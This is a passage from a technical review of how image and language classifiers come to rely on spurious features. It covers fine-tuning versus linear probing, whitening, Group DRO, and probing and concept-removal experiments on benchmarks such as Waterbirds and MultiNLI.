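Compared with linear probing, fine-tuning gained 2.2 points on images like those in training and lost 6.9 on shifted images. The DomainNet dataset accounts for a good part of this loss, which falls to 5.0 points without it. When Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning still scored lower, at 61.3% against 67.1%. Fitting the head before fine-tuning gave the best average on both kinds of images.

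The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the gap. In the linear model, features outside the training directions stay fixed, but in a ResNet-50 trained to classify animals, the features of shifted images changed only 11% less than those of ordinary images. Training the head first reduced both changes by a factor of about 17 or more, as the theory predicts.

Frozen features are preferable only when they are good and the shift is large. With a weaker pretrained encoder, fine-tuning scored 71% on shifted animal images, compared with 66% for the frozen encoder. Fine-tuning also scored higher, 92.3% to 82.7%, on a new test set collected in almost the same way as the training data.

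#### Distortion and spurious correlations

None of the ten tests is a spurious-correlation benchmark, but the argument applies naturally to one. If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, the bird and the background always change together. The direction in which they differ, which a mismatched image requires, never occurs in training. In the standard Waterbirds training set, 5% of the images are mismatched, so that direction does occur and the proof no longer applies in its strict form.

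Accuracy on shifted images can also fall without a drop in core decodability. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment on the satellite images, fine-tuning lowered accuracy outside North America from 36.6% to 32.0%, yet Izmailov and colleagues found that it raised core decodability for every model on a dataset from the same source. The results may differ because Kumar and colleagues fitted the head only to images from North America, whereas Izmailov and colleagues refitted it on data from all regions. Fine-tuning can improve the features for a head fitted on every region and still leave them badly matched to a head fitted on only some.

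Fitting the head first protects good features from damage by a random head, but it does not remove a spurious correlation. A head fitted to target data in which the background correlates with the label will give weight to the background, and fine-tuning then starts from that head.

Recent work still uses the distortion argument. *FACT* (2026), which is about choosing fine-tuning examples, repeats the derivation to criticize the usual practice of updating the whole network. In the same year, however, Gairola and colleagues found that fine-tuning DINOv3 on ordinary photographs greatly improved its score on atypical scenes. Their frozen encoder was apparently a poor starting point for that task, at least at the layer where they fitted the probe.

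## Which of two decodable features a classifier relies on

When a representation carries both the core and the spurious feature, how much the classifier relies on each still depends on the head's weights. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* divides explanations of shortcuts into those based on the statistics of the training data and those based on the model's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Either can make a head rely on the background even though the bird is easy to decode.

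### The incentive in the training data

Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1, equally often, and the spurious feature $a$ agrees with $y$ in 95% of training examples, as the background does in Waterbirds. The representation has two entries, $a$ itself and a noisy copy of the core feature, $z = y + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The head with the lowest average loss is the one that outputs the true log-odds of the label:

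$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1 \mid z,a)}{P(y=-1 \mid z,a)} = \ln\frac{e^{-(z-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(z+1)^2/2}} + a\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2z + 2.94a.$$

A mismatched example with $y=+1$ and $a=-1$ has a score of $2z - 2.94$, so the head classifies it correctly only if $z$ exceeds 1.47. Since $z$ averages 1 for this label, that happens 32% of the time. The head classifies 99% of matched examples correctly, and its mean accuracy is 96%. A head fitted on balanced data gives $a$ no weight and predicts from the sign of $z$, which is correct 84% of the time in every group.

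The head that ignores $a$ would be 12 points less accurate on data like the training set, so relying on $a$ is not a training failure. Collecting more such data would only make the estimate of $2z + 2.94a$ more precise.

Reducing the noise in the core feature greatly improves the best head's accuracy on mismatched examples. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best head computes $2z/\sigma^2 + 2.94a$. Its accuracy on mismatched examples is $\Phi(1/\sigma - 1.47\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The balanced head has accuracy $\Phi(1/\sigma)$.

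| Core noise $\sigma$ | Balanced head, every group (%) | Trained head, mean (%) | Trained head, mismatched (%) | Predictions that change when $a$ is flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1 | 96.0 | 31.8 | 67.5 |
| 0.75 | 90.9 | 97.3 | 59.1 | 40.2 |
| 0.5 | 97.7 | 99.2 | 89.7 | 10.0 |

The last column measures reliance. Flipping $a$ shifts the log-odds by 5.9 in all three rows, but the shift rarely changes the prediction when the core feature is clearer. Spurious decodability is 100% in every row, so we can't use it to tell which row a classifier belongs to. Halving the noise raises core decodability by 14 points and accuracy on mismatched examples by 58 points.

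This model fits the Waterbirds results surprisingly well. A noise level of 0.63 reproduces the 74.9% worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues found for their ERM network. With that noise level, the model predicts a mean accuracy of 98.2% and a core decodability of 94.5%, compared with measured values of 98.1% and 92.9%. Some of this agreement must be luck because, unlike in the model, landbirds outnumber waterbirds and the encoder represents the background imperfectly.

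MultiNLI shows a similar tendency across models. In the measurements of Izmailov and colleagues, the worst-group accuracy of a BERT-Base trained from random weights, with its own head, was 19.4 points below its core decodability. The shortfall was 7.7 points for the pretrained BERT-Base and 3.6 for DeBERTa-Large, the model with the highest core decodability. (DeBERTa-Base breaks the order, with 1.9.)

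Better pretraining can therefore reduce reliance on the spurious feature $a$ by making the core feature clearer, but it doesn't reduce the weight on $a$, which is 2.94 at every noise level. Consistent with this, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) compared fine-tuned pretrained models with models trained from scratch and concluded that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps when a model has to extrapolate to a new domain but not when the training data are biased. The worked example suggests, however, that the bias loses most of its effect on predictions if pretraining supplies a nearly noise-free core feature, as ImageNet-22k may do for birds.

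### The bias towards high-variance directions

The example does not cover heads that fit the training data perfectly. Its head misclassifies most of the mismatched training examples, whereas the Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly. When a head can separate the training data perfectly, many different weight vectors do so, and scaling up any of them brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The correlation in the data therefore no longer determines the weights by itself.

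Logistic regression with a vanishing $\ell_2$ penalty then approaches the max-margin classifier, and so does gradient descent without a penalty. This classifier has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

Small weights look like a neutral preference. Holstege and colleagues show in their paper of September 2026 that it isn't, by writing the same problem in other coordinates. Let the centred representations $x_i$ have covariance matrix $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the directions in which the vectors vary independently and $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$. Whitening rotates the vectors onto these directions and divides by the standard deviations, so that the variance is 1 in each:

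$$\tilde{x} = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top x, \qquad v = \Lambda^{1/2}U^\top w.$$

The scores are unchanged, because $v^\top\tilde{x} = w^\top x$. But the quantity to be minimized becomes

$$\lVert w \rVert_2^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Here $v_k$ is the change in the score from moving one standard deviation in direction $k$. For the same effect on the score, a direction with variance 25 adds a twenty-fifth as much to the sum as a direction with variance 1. If the background varies more strongly than the bird in the representation, the max-margin head will use the background more than its usefulness warrants. With an $\ell_2$ penalty of fixed strength, the loss includes the same sum, so the bias doesn't depend on the classes being perfectly separated.

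Their synthetic data illustrate this in a case where the core feature is almost noise-free and the incentive from the previous example is negligible. The 1,000 training examples each have a core coordinate close to ±1, a spurious coordinate close to ±5 that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and about 2,000 noise coordinates with a combined squared length of about 400.

A rough calculation shows what the head will do, counting cost as the squared length of the weights:

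- Using only the core coordinate takes a weight of 1, at a cost of 1.
- Using only the spurious coordinate takes a weight of 0.2, at a cost of 0.04. The 100 or so mismatched examples then have a score of −1, and the head must memorize each one from its noise, at a cost of about 0.01 apiece. The total is about 1.04.
- Using both equally gives matched examples a score of 1 and mismatched ones a score of 0. The core weight costs 0.25, the spurious weight 0.01 and the memorizing 0.25, which adds up to 0.51.

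The mixture incurs half the penalty of the alternatives. But on a new mismatched example, the two features' contributions cancel and the memorized noise does not help. The head's prediction is then close to chance, even though its training accuracy is perfect and the core feature alone would have sufficed.

Whitening removes the advantage the spurious coordinate gets from its larger scale. Holstege and colleagues derive the limiting weights for large samples with more noise coordinates than examples. With the settings above, their formula gives contributions of 0.97 from the core coordinate and 0.02 from the spurious one. In their simulations, whitening made worst-group accuracy nearly perfect when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. When there were more, accuracy was still far higher than with the unwhitened head.

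With whitening, minimizing $\lVert v \rVert_2^2$ is the same as minimizing the sum of the squared training scores, subject to each score being at least 1. This penalizes a head that uses the background, because such a head gives matched examples larger scores than mismatched ones, and the excess increases the sum.

Estimating the covariance matrix is the step most prone to error. If the number of coordinates is close to the number of examples, some estimated variances are close to zero, and dividing by them inflates directions that contain only noise. Simple whitening performed poorly in this case in the simulations. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the estimated variances before the division.

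### What whitening gained on the benchmarks

Holstege and colleagues then fitted heads to the representations of fine-tuned ResNet-50s on Waterbirds and CelebA and of fine-tuned BERTs on MultiNLI. They used the correlated training data, balancing it by label when the labels were unequal but never by group. The 13.5-point gain from whitening on Waterbirds is relative to no preprocessing. Relative to standardization, which rescales each coordinate separately, the gain was 23.6 points. Whitening also gave a significant gain on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Results were similar with a DINO vision transformer and the newer DeBERTa, except that standardization did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

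To check the mechanism, they measured how closely each head aligned with high-variance directions, using the ratio $w^\top\Sigma w / w^\top w$. The ordinary head aligned with the highest-variance directions, and whitening moved it to directions with much less variance.

This ratio cannot be the whole explanation. Standardization also lowered it, though less than whitening did, yet the two Waterbirds gains imply that standardized heads had worst-group accuracy about 10 points lower than heads without any preprocessing. On MultiNLI, whitening also moved the head away from high-variance directions, but worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that whitening helps only if the high-variance features are the spurious ones, and whitening includes no way to check this.

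Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, even though DFR already uses balanced data, probably because there were too few examples. The validation set in this experiment kept the spurious correlation and contained only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced subset had only 52 images. With so few images, the result depends heavily on which of the perfectly fitting heads training selects. Balanced subsets were at least 14 times larger on CelebA and MultiNLI, where whitening made no significant difference to DFR.

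Whitening does not stop the spurious feature from helping to predict the labels in the training data. In the example with $2z + 2.94a$, rescaling $a$ would change its weight in inverse proportion and leave every prediction unchanged.

### ERM and Group DRO

Both explanations place the fault in the head. If they are right, a training method that reduces reliance on the spurious feature should be able to do so without improving the encoder. Group DRO allows a test, because it trains the whole network and raises worst-group accuracy a great deal. Its objective replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

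$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \left( \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_g}\left[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\right] + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right),$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of group $g$, $n_g$ is its number of training examples, and the constant $C$ sets how much extra attention small groups get. A head that follows the background has a high loss on waterbirds on land, so the objective penalizes it directly.

In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues trained networks with ERM and with Group DRO, then applied DFR to both. They stopped Group DRO at the epoch with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

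| Dataset | ERM, own head (%) | Group DRO, own head (%) | ERM, new head (%) | Group DRO, new head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 90.7 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 91.1 |
| FMOW | 31.4 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 42.5 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 77.3 |

With the original heads, Group DRO leads by 21.8 points on Waterbirds and 46.6 points on CelebA. With new heads, it trails by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and leads by 1.7 on CelebA. If Group DRO had improved the encoder's representation of birds, a new head should have been able to use that improvement, and the lead on Waterbirds should have remained.

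Results for the original Group DRO heads support the same conclusion. Refitting improved them only on FMOW, where the validation images come from later years than the training images and a new head can adapt to the change. On the other datasets, Group DRO had already found weights about as good as DFR's.

On CivilComments, refitting even lowered the Group DRO network's score by 3.1 points, from 80.4% to 77.3%. The original head is also a linear classifier on the same representation, so the representation supports at least 80.4%, and the refitted score is an underestimate. A fairer comparison uses the better of each encoder's original and refitted heads. Group DRO's encoder then leads by 1.7 points on CelebA, 1.6 on CivilComments and 0.9 on both FMOW and MultiNLI, and trails by 0.4 on Waterbirds. Group DRO may improve the features slightly, but this accounts for very little of its gain on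 CelebA and CivilComments. Its gain on FMOW was very small to begin with.

Waterbirds is weak evidence for the general claim because pretraining alone makes the birds easy to decode, and neither method can improve on that much. MultiNLI is a better test. Training nearly doubles BERT-Base's core decodability there, so the choice of method could have made a large difference, but the two encoders' core decodability still ended up within a point of each other.

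Izmailov and colleagues tuned Group DRO over a grid of learning rates, penalties and values of $C$ but did not tune ERM for worst-group accuracy, so the settings did not favour ERM either.

Early stopping also acts mainly on the head. Without it, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.5%, no better than ERM's, but a new head on the same encoder reached 88.2%. Late in training, the original head had come to weight the background more heavily, while the encoder kept nearly all of its information about the birds. This is roughly what one would expect if networks that fit every training example drift towards a max-margin solution, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

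On CelebA, ERM networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings, about 5 points below the best, but the highest core decodability. Reweighting the groups, with early stopping, brought worst-group accuracy to 77.4% on Waterbirds and 83.7% on CelebA. With new heads, these networks were within half a point of ERM.

### Extractability before fine-tuning

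The comparisons so far used a fixed encoder or were made after training, but someone about to fine-tune a model would rather know in advance which feature it will rely on. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict this for language models from how easily each feature can be extracted and how many training examples contradict the spurious one.

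A probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. But after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT classifies "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because both contain the same words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with such overlap are labeled entailment.

They measured extractability by Voita and Titov's description length, which is lower for features that a classifier learns quickly. Relative extractability is the spurious feature's description length divided by the core feature's, so a high value means the core feature is comparatively easy to extract. They measured contrary evidence as the share of training examples in which the spurious feature occurs without the core one.

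The first experiment trained a small recurrent network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors on sequences with only the spurious feature once 0.1% of the training data contradicted that feature. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers are equal, its description length was about a thousand times that of the spurious feature, and the network kept making errors even when a large part of the data contradicted the spurious feature.

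The second experiment used pretrained models and 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences generated from templates. In one dataset, the core feature is whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is whether the noun just before the verb is singular. For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of contrary examples at which the fine-tuned model classified almost perfectly. This share tended to be smaller when the core feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. Its rank correlation with relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was the easier of the two to extract, models learned it even if the training data never separated the two features.

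These core features predict the label perfectly, and BERT and T5 could learn each of them when no shortcut was available. Unlike in the worked example, then, noise in the core feature can't explain the preference. The preference must come from how the models learn, perhaps because an easy feature reduces the loss before a hard one has time to develop, as in the calculations of Qiu and colleagues.

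Lovering and colleagues let the whole network train when they measured description length, so the measure reflects how quickly fine-tuning can learn a feature, not how easily a linear probe can read it from frozen vectors. This limits the result as evidence about probes and makes it less surprising, since one kind of fine-tuning is predicting another. The evidence is also correlational and comes from 20 artificial datasets that reuse a handful of spurious features. Lovering and colleagues suggest that first training a model on an intermediate task, to make one feature more extractable, could show whether extractability affects which feature the model relies on.

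### Feature strength

A study from August 2026 compared frozen probes with fine-tuning on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. It made two features agree in every training example, so that both predicted the label equally well and any reliance on one over the other came from the classifier rather than the data. In one case, one class contained only Spanish code and the other only English prose. The study then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code to see whether it relied on the language or on whether the text was code.

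The study covered 37 features, from capital letters and hedging to lying and harmful advice. They form 663 usable pairs, and each pair can be correlated in two ways, which makes 1,326 contests. A language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that each had the intended features.

The result of a contest is a margin: the average log-odds in favour of one feature over the other on the two held-out kinds of passage. The authors then gave each feature $i$ a single number, its strength $s_i$, chosen so that the margins come as close as possible to

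$$m_{ij} \approx s_i - s_j.$$

Chess ratings work similarly, in that each player has one number and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result. Leaving out one pair of features at a time and predicting it from the rest identified the right winner in 96.5% of pairs for linear probes on a passage's average activation, and in 92.4% for fine-tuning. The predicted margins explained 85% of the variance for the probes and 74% for fine-tuning.

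The language of the text and replacing letters with digits throughout were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn some accidental difference between the honest and dishonest examples instead.

For probes, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Let $d_A$ be the difference that feature $A$ makes to the average activation, and $d_B$ the difference that $B$ makes. The two training classes differ by $d_A + d_B$, and a strongly regularized probe points roughly in that direction. A passage with $A$ but without $B$ lies at $(d_A - d_B)/2$ from the centre, so its score is proportional to

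$$(d_A + d_B)^\top \frac{d_A - d_B}{2} = \frac{\lVert d_A \rVert^2 - \lVert d_B \rVert^2}{2}.$$

The probe relies on whichever feature changes the activations more. This is the same bias toward high-variance directions, in a model and task very different from Waterbirds.

Fine-tuning follows this rule much less closely. Across the 37 features, the rank correlation between probe strength and fine-tuning strength was only 0.63. Planted marks, such as one random string in an otherwise ordinary passage, barely changed the average activation but strongly influenced fine-tuning. The experiments did not show why. The choice of token seems to matter here, as it did for BERT. The difference a feature makes to the activation at the final token, where the model is about to answer, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with fine-tuning strength.

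Instructions widened the gap between fine-tuning and probing. When the prompt named the feature to classify by, the fine-tuned model usually relied on it more, while the probe on averaged activations hardly changed. A probe on a frozen model is therefore a poor guide to which of two features the same model will use after fine-tuning. Lovering and colleagues may have predicted the results of fine-tuning well partly because they measured extractability by fine-tuning.

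Assigning each feature a single strength also does not always predict which one a model will use. When positive mood was paired with confident wording in training, the fine-tuned model learned to use mood, but when positive mood was paired with hedged wording, it learned to use confidence. When two features were nearly equal in strength, the model collapsed in about 40% of fine-tuning runs, giving almost every passage the same label.

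The authors consider the work slightly less rigorous than an interim research update. An automated system ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The authors think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but they are about 80% confident in the overall story. They are most worried about the generated passages. The best reason for some confidence in the rankings is that they were similar in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

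The study also added training passages that broke the correlation, with labels that followed the weaker feature. Their effect depended on their number, not their share of the data. Lovering and colleagues could not have separated the two, because they kept the size of the initial training set fixed within each experiment, so number and share rose together. Adding every passage of one held-out kind, such as all the Spanish prose, was enough for the classifier to get the remaining kind right in 69% of pairs. The classifier regularly failed when the stronger feature exceeded the weaker one by more than about 12.7 in log-odds, and most of those failures involved behaviours such as lying.

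## Whether a trained model uses a feature that can be decoded

In the worked example with a noisy core feature, the spurious feature was equally decodable at every noise level, but reliance on it varied. A high probe score shows that a linear classifier can recover a feature from the representation, but it doesn't show that the model's output depends on that feature.

Suppose that changing the background moves an image's vector by $d$. The score of a linear head with weights $w$ then changes by $w^\top d$. A probe with weights $u$ can decode the background if $u^\top d$ is large compared with the other variation along $u$, and this condition does not constrain $w$. In the toy representation with entries $c$ for the bird and $s$ for the background, a probe decodes the background perfectly, but a head that computes only $c$ does not rely on it.

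The opposite failure, reliance without decodability, is harder to produce at the input to the head. Suppose that switching land to water changes the prediction in a share $r$ of images, always from landbird to waterbird. On balanced data, the head's own output then works as a guess about the background, with accuracy

$$\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

If the best linear classifier decodes the background with average accuracy $A$, the switch can therefore change at most a share $2A-1$ of predictions. An accuracy of 60% limits the changes to 20% of predictions, whereas 91% allows up to 82%. Low decodability of a spurious feature limits how much the model can rely on it, provided the probe is close to the best possible, but high decodability is compatible with almost any degree of reliance.

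This limit fails if the direction of the change depends on another feature, as in an XOR. It also doesn't apply to earlier layers or to tokens that the head doesn't receive. In these cases, a feature can affect the output even though a linear probe barely detects it.

Evidence that a model uses a feature has to come from an intervention, in which a researcher changes the feature in the input, or the part of the representation that carries it, and observes the effect on the output.

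### Changing the input

Waterbirds suits the first kind of test because its images are composites. Kirichenko and colleagues use the term logit additivity for their finding that a trained network's score for a full image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird on plain grey and the background alone:

$$\text{score}(\text{bird}, \text{background}) \approx a(\text{bird}) + b(\text{background}).$$

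If this held exactly, replacing a land background with a water background would shift the score by $b(\text{water}) - b(\text{land})$ for any bird. That difference directly measures how much the model relies on the background. The shift changes the prediction only when the bird's own contribution is too weak to outweigh it.

The full score correlated more closely with the score for the bird alone than with the score for the background alone. Birds and backgrounds are independent in the test set, so the bird apparently accounts for more of the variation in the network's output. Worst-group errors can still be common, because the background's smaller contribution is enough to change the prediction when the bird's contribution is weak.

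The evidence for additivity consists of scatter plots, and a bird on plain grey is an unusual input that may add something to the score. The sum is a good approximation for this network, but it is not a general law about core and spurious features.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, using the background as the label. When the bird matched the background in 95% of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on normal images and 93.1% on scenes without birds. When it matched in all of them, accuracy was 36.1% and 92.7%. So the network uses both features rather than simply favoring backgrounds over birds, and whichever one is spurious can cause errors.

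Text is harder to edit this cleanly. Changing only the tense of a sentence may also change whether another sentence follows from it. Researchers who work on text have therefore often changed the training data or the representation instead.

### Features that a task doesn't require

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) made a linguistic property useless for a task and checked whether a probe could still decode it. They selected the 69,652 MultiNLI training pairs in which both sentences have a main verb in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help to distinguish entailment from contradiction. They built similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects, and trained comparison models on random MultiNLI samples of the same size.

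The models were small by later standards. One summed the vectors of the words in a sentence, and three used a recurrent network that processed the sentence in both directions. The probe had one hidden layer, and its training and test sentences used different words for the property, so it could not succeed by memorizing those words.

A probe decoded tense with 82.8% accuracy from a recurrent network trained only on the past tense, compared with 82.9% from its counterpart trained on mixed tenses. Across the four models and three properties, where chance accuracy was 50%, restricting the training data never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.6 points.

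Much of this information came from the models' initial pretrained word vectors. In the same kind of recurrent network trained on all of MultiNLI, starting with random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. As with the birds in ImageNet, a probe applied after training partly measures information the model had before training. But even with random starting vectors, probes could decode the properties above chance, and about equally well whether or not the properties varied in the training data.

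To rule out leftover grammatical information as an explanation, Ravichander and colleagues used a synthetic task in which the label depended only on whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings, independently of the label. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance. The probe did worse on networks with smaller representations, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may keep information simply because nothing forces it out.

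The control datasets are imperfect, since the automatic rules for identifying tense agreed with an existing set of labels only 89% of the time. The experiment shows that probe accuracy would be similar even if a model trained on all of MultiNLI ignored tense, but it doesn't show that such a model does ignore it.

### Removing a feature from the representation

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether BERT uses a property, by deleting it from the model's representation and measuring how much worse its word predictions became.

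1. Fit a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech, to the vectors that enter the word-prediction layer.
2. Remove the direction that the probe uses. For a binary property and a probe with weights $w$, each vector $h$ becomes

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

3. Fit a new probe to the changed vectors and remove its direction too. Repeat until a probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the commonest value.
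4. Pass the final vectors to the word-prediction layer and compare its accuracy with the original.

Deleting anything from a vector may lower accuracy, so one control removes the same number of random directions. A second control gives the correct value of the property back to the model and retrains the layers that follow. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the drop.

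Before removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. (The words were visible in the input, so this is an easier task than filling in a blank.)

| Property | Directions removed | Commonest value (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
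| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a feature that is decodable but not used. A probe found them with 83–85% accuracy, yet removing them did not harm word prediction. Removing the coarse part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 points for removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing them meant removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much.

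Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removing a property (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.871). This result is fragile because it rests on six properties whose raw accuracies are hard to compare. For example, always answering "not a named entity" is already 86% accurate. If the properties are instead ranked by how much the probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the most common value, the figures in the table give a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word prediction. Decodability may therefore be a rough guide to use across these properties, although it can be wrong for a particular property, as it is for phrase boundaries.

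BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess a hidden word, as in its pretraining, but not when it can see the word. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing information at random lowered it to 57.3%.

### How removal tests can mislead

The procedure assumes that the probe's direction corresponds to the property and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can be false even when the property has its own entries in the representation and those entries predict it perfectly.

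A small example with birds illustrates their argument about max-margin probes. Each vector has one entry $m$ for the bird, positive for waterbirds, and one entry $p$ for the background, positive for water. Matched images lie at $(m,p) = (1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Mismatched images lie at $(1,-2)$ and $(-1,2)$, so their backgrounds are more distinct in this example. The head uses only $m$ and classifies every image correctly.

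A probe for the background could use $p$ alone, with a weight of 1. The max-margin probe instead minimizes $w_m^2 + w_p^2$ subject to

$$w_m + w_p \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_m + 2w_p \ge 1,$$

and the solution is $w_m = 1/3$ and $w_p = 2/3$. Using some of the bird lets the probe reach the same margin with smaller weights, because the bird agrees with the background in exactly those images where the background is faint. Removing the probe's direction then turns the bird entry into

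$$m' = 0.4\,(2m - p).$$

The unchanged head's score now depends on the background, though it did not before. The score falls from 1 to 0.4 for a waterbird on water and rises to 1.6 for a waterbird on land. A researcher who saw these changes might wrongly conclude that the original head used the background.

Repeating the removal can make things worse by erasing bird type along with background. If the two match in 95% of the images, bird type predicts background with 95% accuracy, so no procedure can reduce a background probe to chance without also erasing bird type. Balancing the groups removes this correlation, but it does not guarantee that the probe uses only the background, because the max-margin solution depends on where the examples lie and not on how many each group contains.

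Kumar, Tan and Sharma found both problems in experiments on a synthetic task and on real text, including MultiNLI. The more strongly the unwanted property correlated with the task, the more of the task's own features the removal destroyed, until the classifier did no better than chance. When the original classifier did not use the property, removal either made it start using the property or lowered its accuracy, however strong the correlation was. The alternative of training the encoder against a probe often left about as much of the property in place as ordinary training did.

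They name amnesic probing as one of the affected methods. A control that restores the removed property addresses part of the objection. When Elazar and colleagues restored the coarse part of speech to BERT, word prediction recovered fully, so the loss of other information probably did not cause the 32-point drop. When they restored grammatical relations, word prediction recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that the removal had also erased other information.

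The result is also ambiguous when removing a feature leaves the output unchanged. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may have a redundant copy of the information or another computation that leads to the same answer. Removing a feature with linear probes can also leave nonlinear information about it that later layers can use. This isn't a problem when the vector goes straight into a linear head, as in the image classifiers on Waterbirds, but correlated features remain a risk there.

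### Debiased models with a more decodable bias

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found that spurious features became easier to decode when models became less reliant on them. This is evidence against using spurious decodability as a measure of robustness.

One bias they studied was a shortcut that BERT learns from MultiNLI, which is to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. The HANS test set, built to expose this shortcut, contains pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it.

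The debiasing methods all use a second, weaker model that captures the bias. Debiased focal loss, for example, multiplies the main model's loss on each training example by $(1-p_b)^\gamma$, where $p_b$ is the probability that the weaker model assigns to the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example has a weight of 0.01 if $p_b$ is 0.9 and 0.81 if $p_b$ is 0.1. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples whose labels the bias does not predict.

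Mendelson and Belinkov then trained linear probes to detect complete overlap, on equal numbers of pairs with and without it. They measured accuracy and compression, which is the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. Higher compression means the overlap is easier to extract.

| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | HANS, no entailment (%) |
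|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
| Debiased focal loss, weak model trained first | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| Debiased focal loss, both trained together | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 |

(Confidence regularization makes the training targets less confident where the weaker model does well, and product of experts combines the two models' predictions during training. The HANS scores are means over five runs and vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points for ordinary fine-tuning.)

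Every debiased model in the table scored higher on HANS than the ordinary model, and overlap was easier to decode from each of them. Choosing the fine-tuned model with the lowest spurious decodability would therefore have selected the least robust one. The relation is only a tendency, since confidence regularization has higher compression than product of experts but a lower HANS score.

This makes sense if a model has to detect overlap to avoid treating it as proof of entailment. For example, if a network checks the word order of overlapping pairs before classifying most of them as entailments, it has to detect which pairs overlap. The probing experiment does not test this explanation.

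A model could do well on the HANS examples without entailment by learning to reject overlapping pairs, while still relying on overlap as much as before. High accuracy on these examples is therefore good evidence that the models no longer follow the original shortcut, but weaker evidence that overlap has stopped affecting their output. Changing the overlap within a pair while keeping its meaning fixed would test this directly.

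For the same reason, the high spurious decodability of Waterbirds networks is weak evidence about their robustness. DFR does not change the encoder, so spurious decodability is identical before and after DFR, even when worst-group accuracy rises by 18 points. This does not show whether erasing the spurious feature would help further, and any attempt to erase it runs the risks that Kumar, Tan and Sharma describe.

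### Transplanting activations

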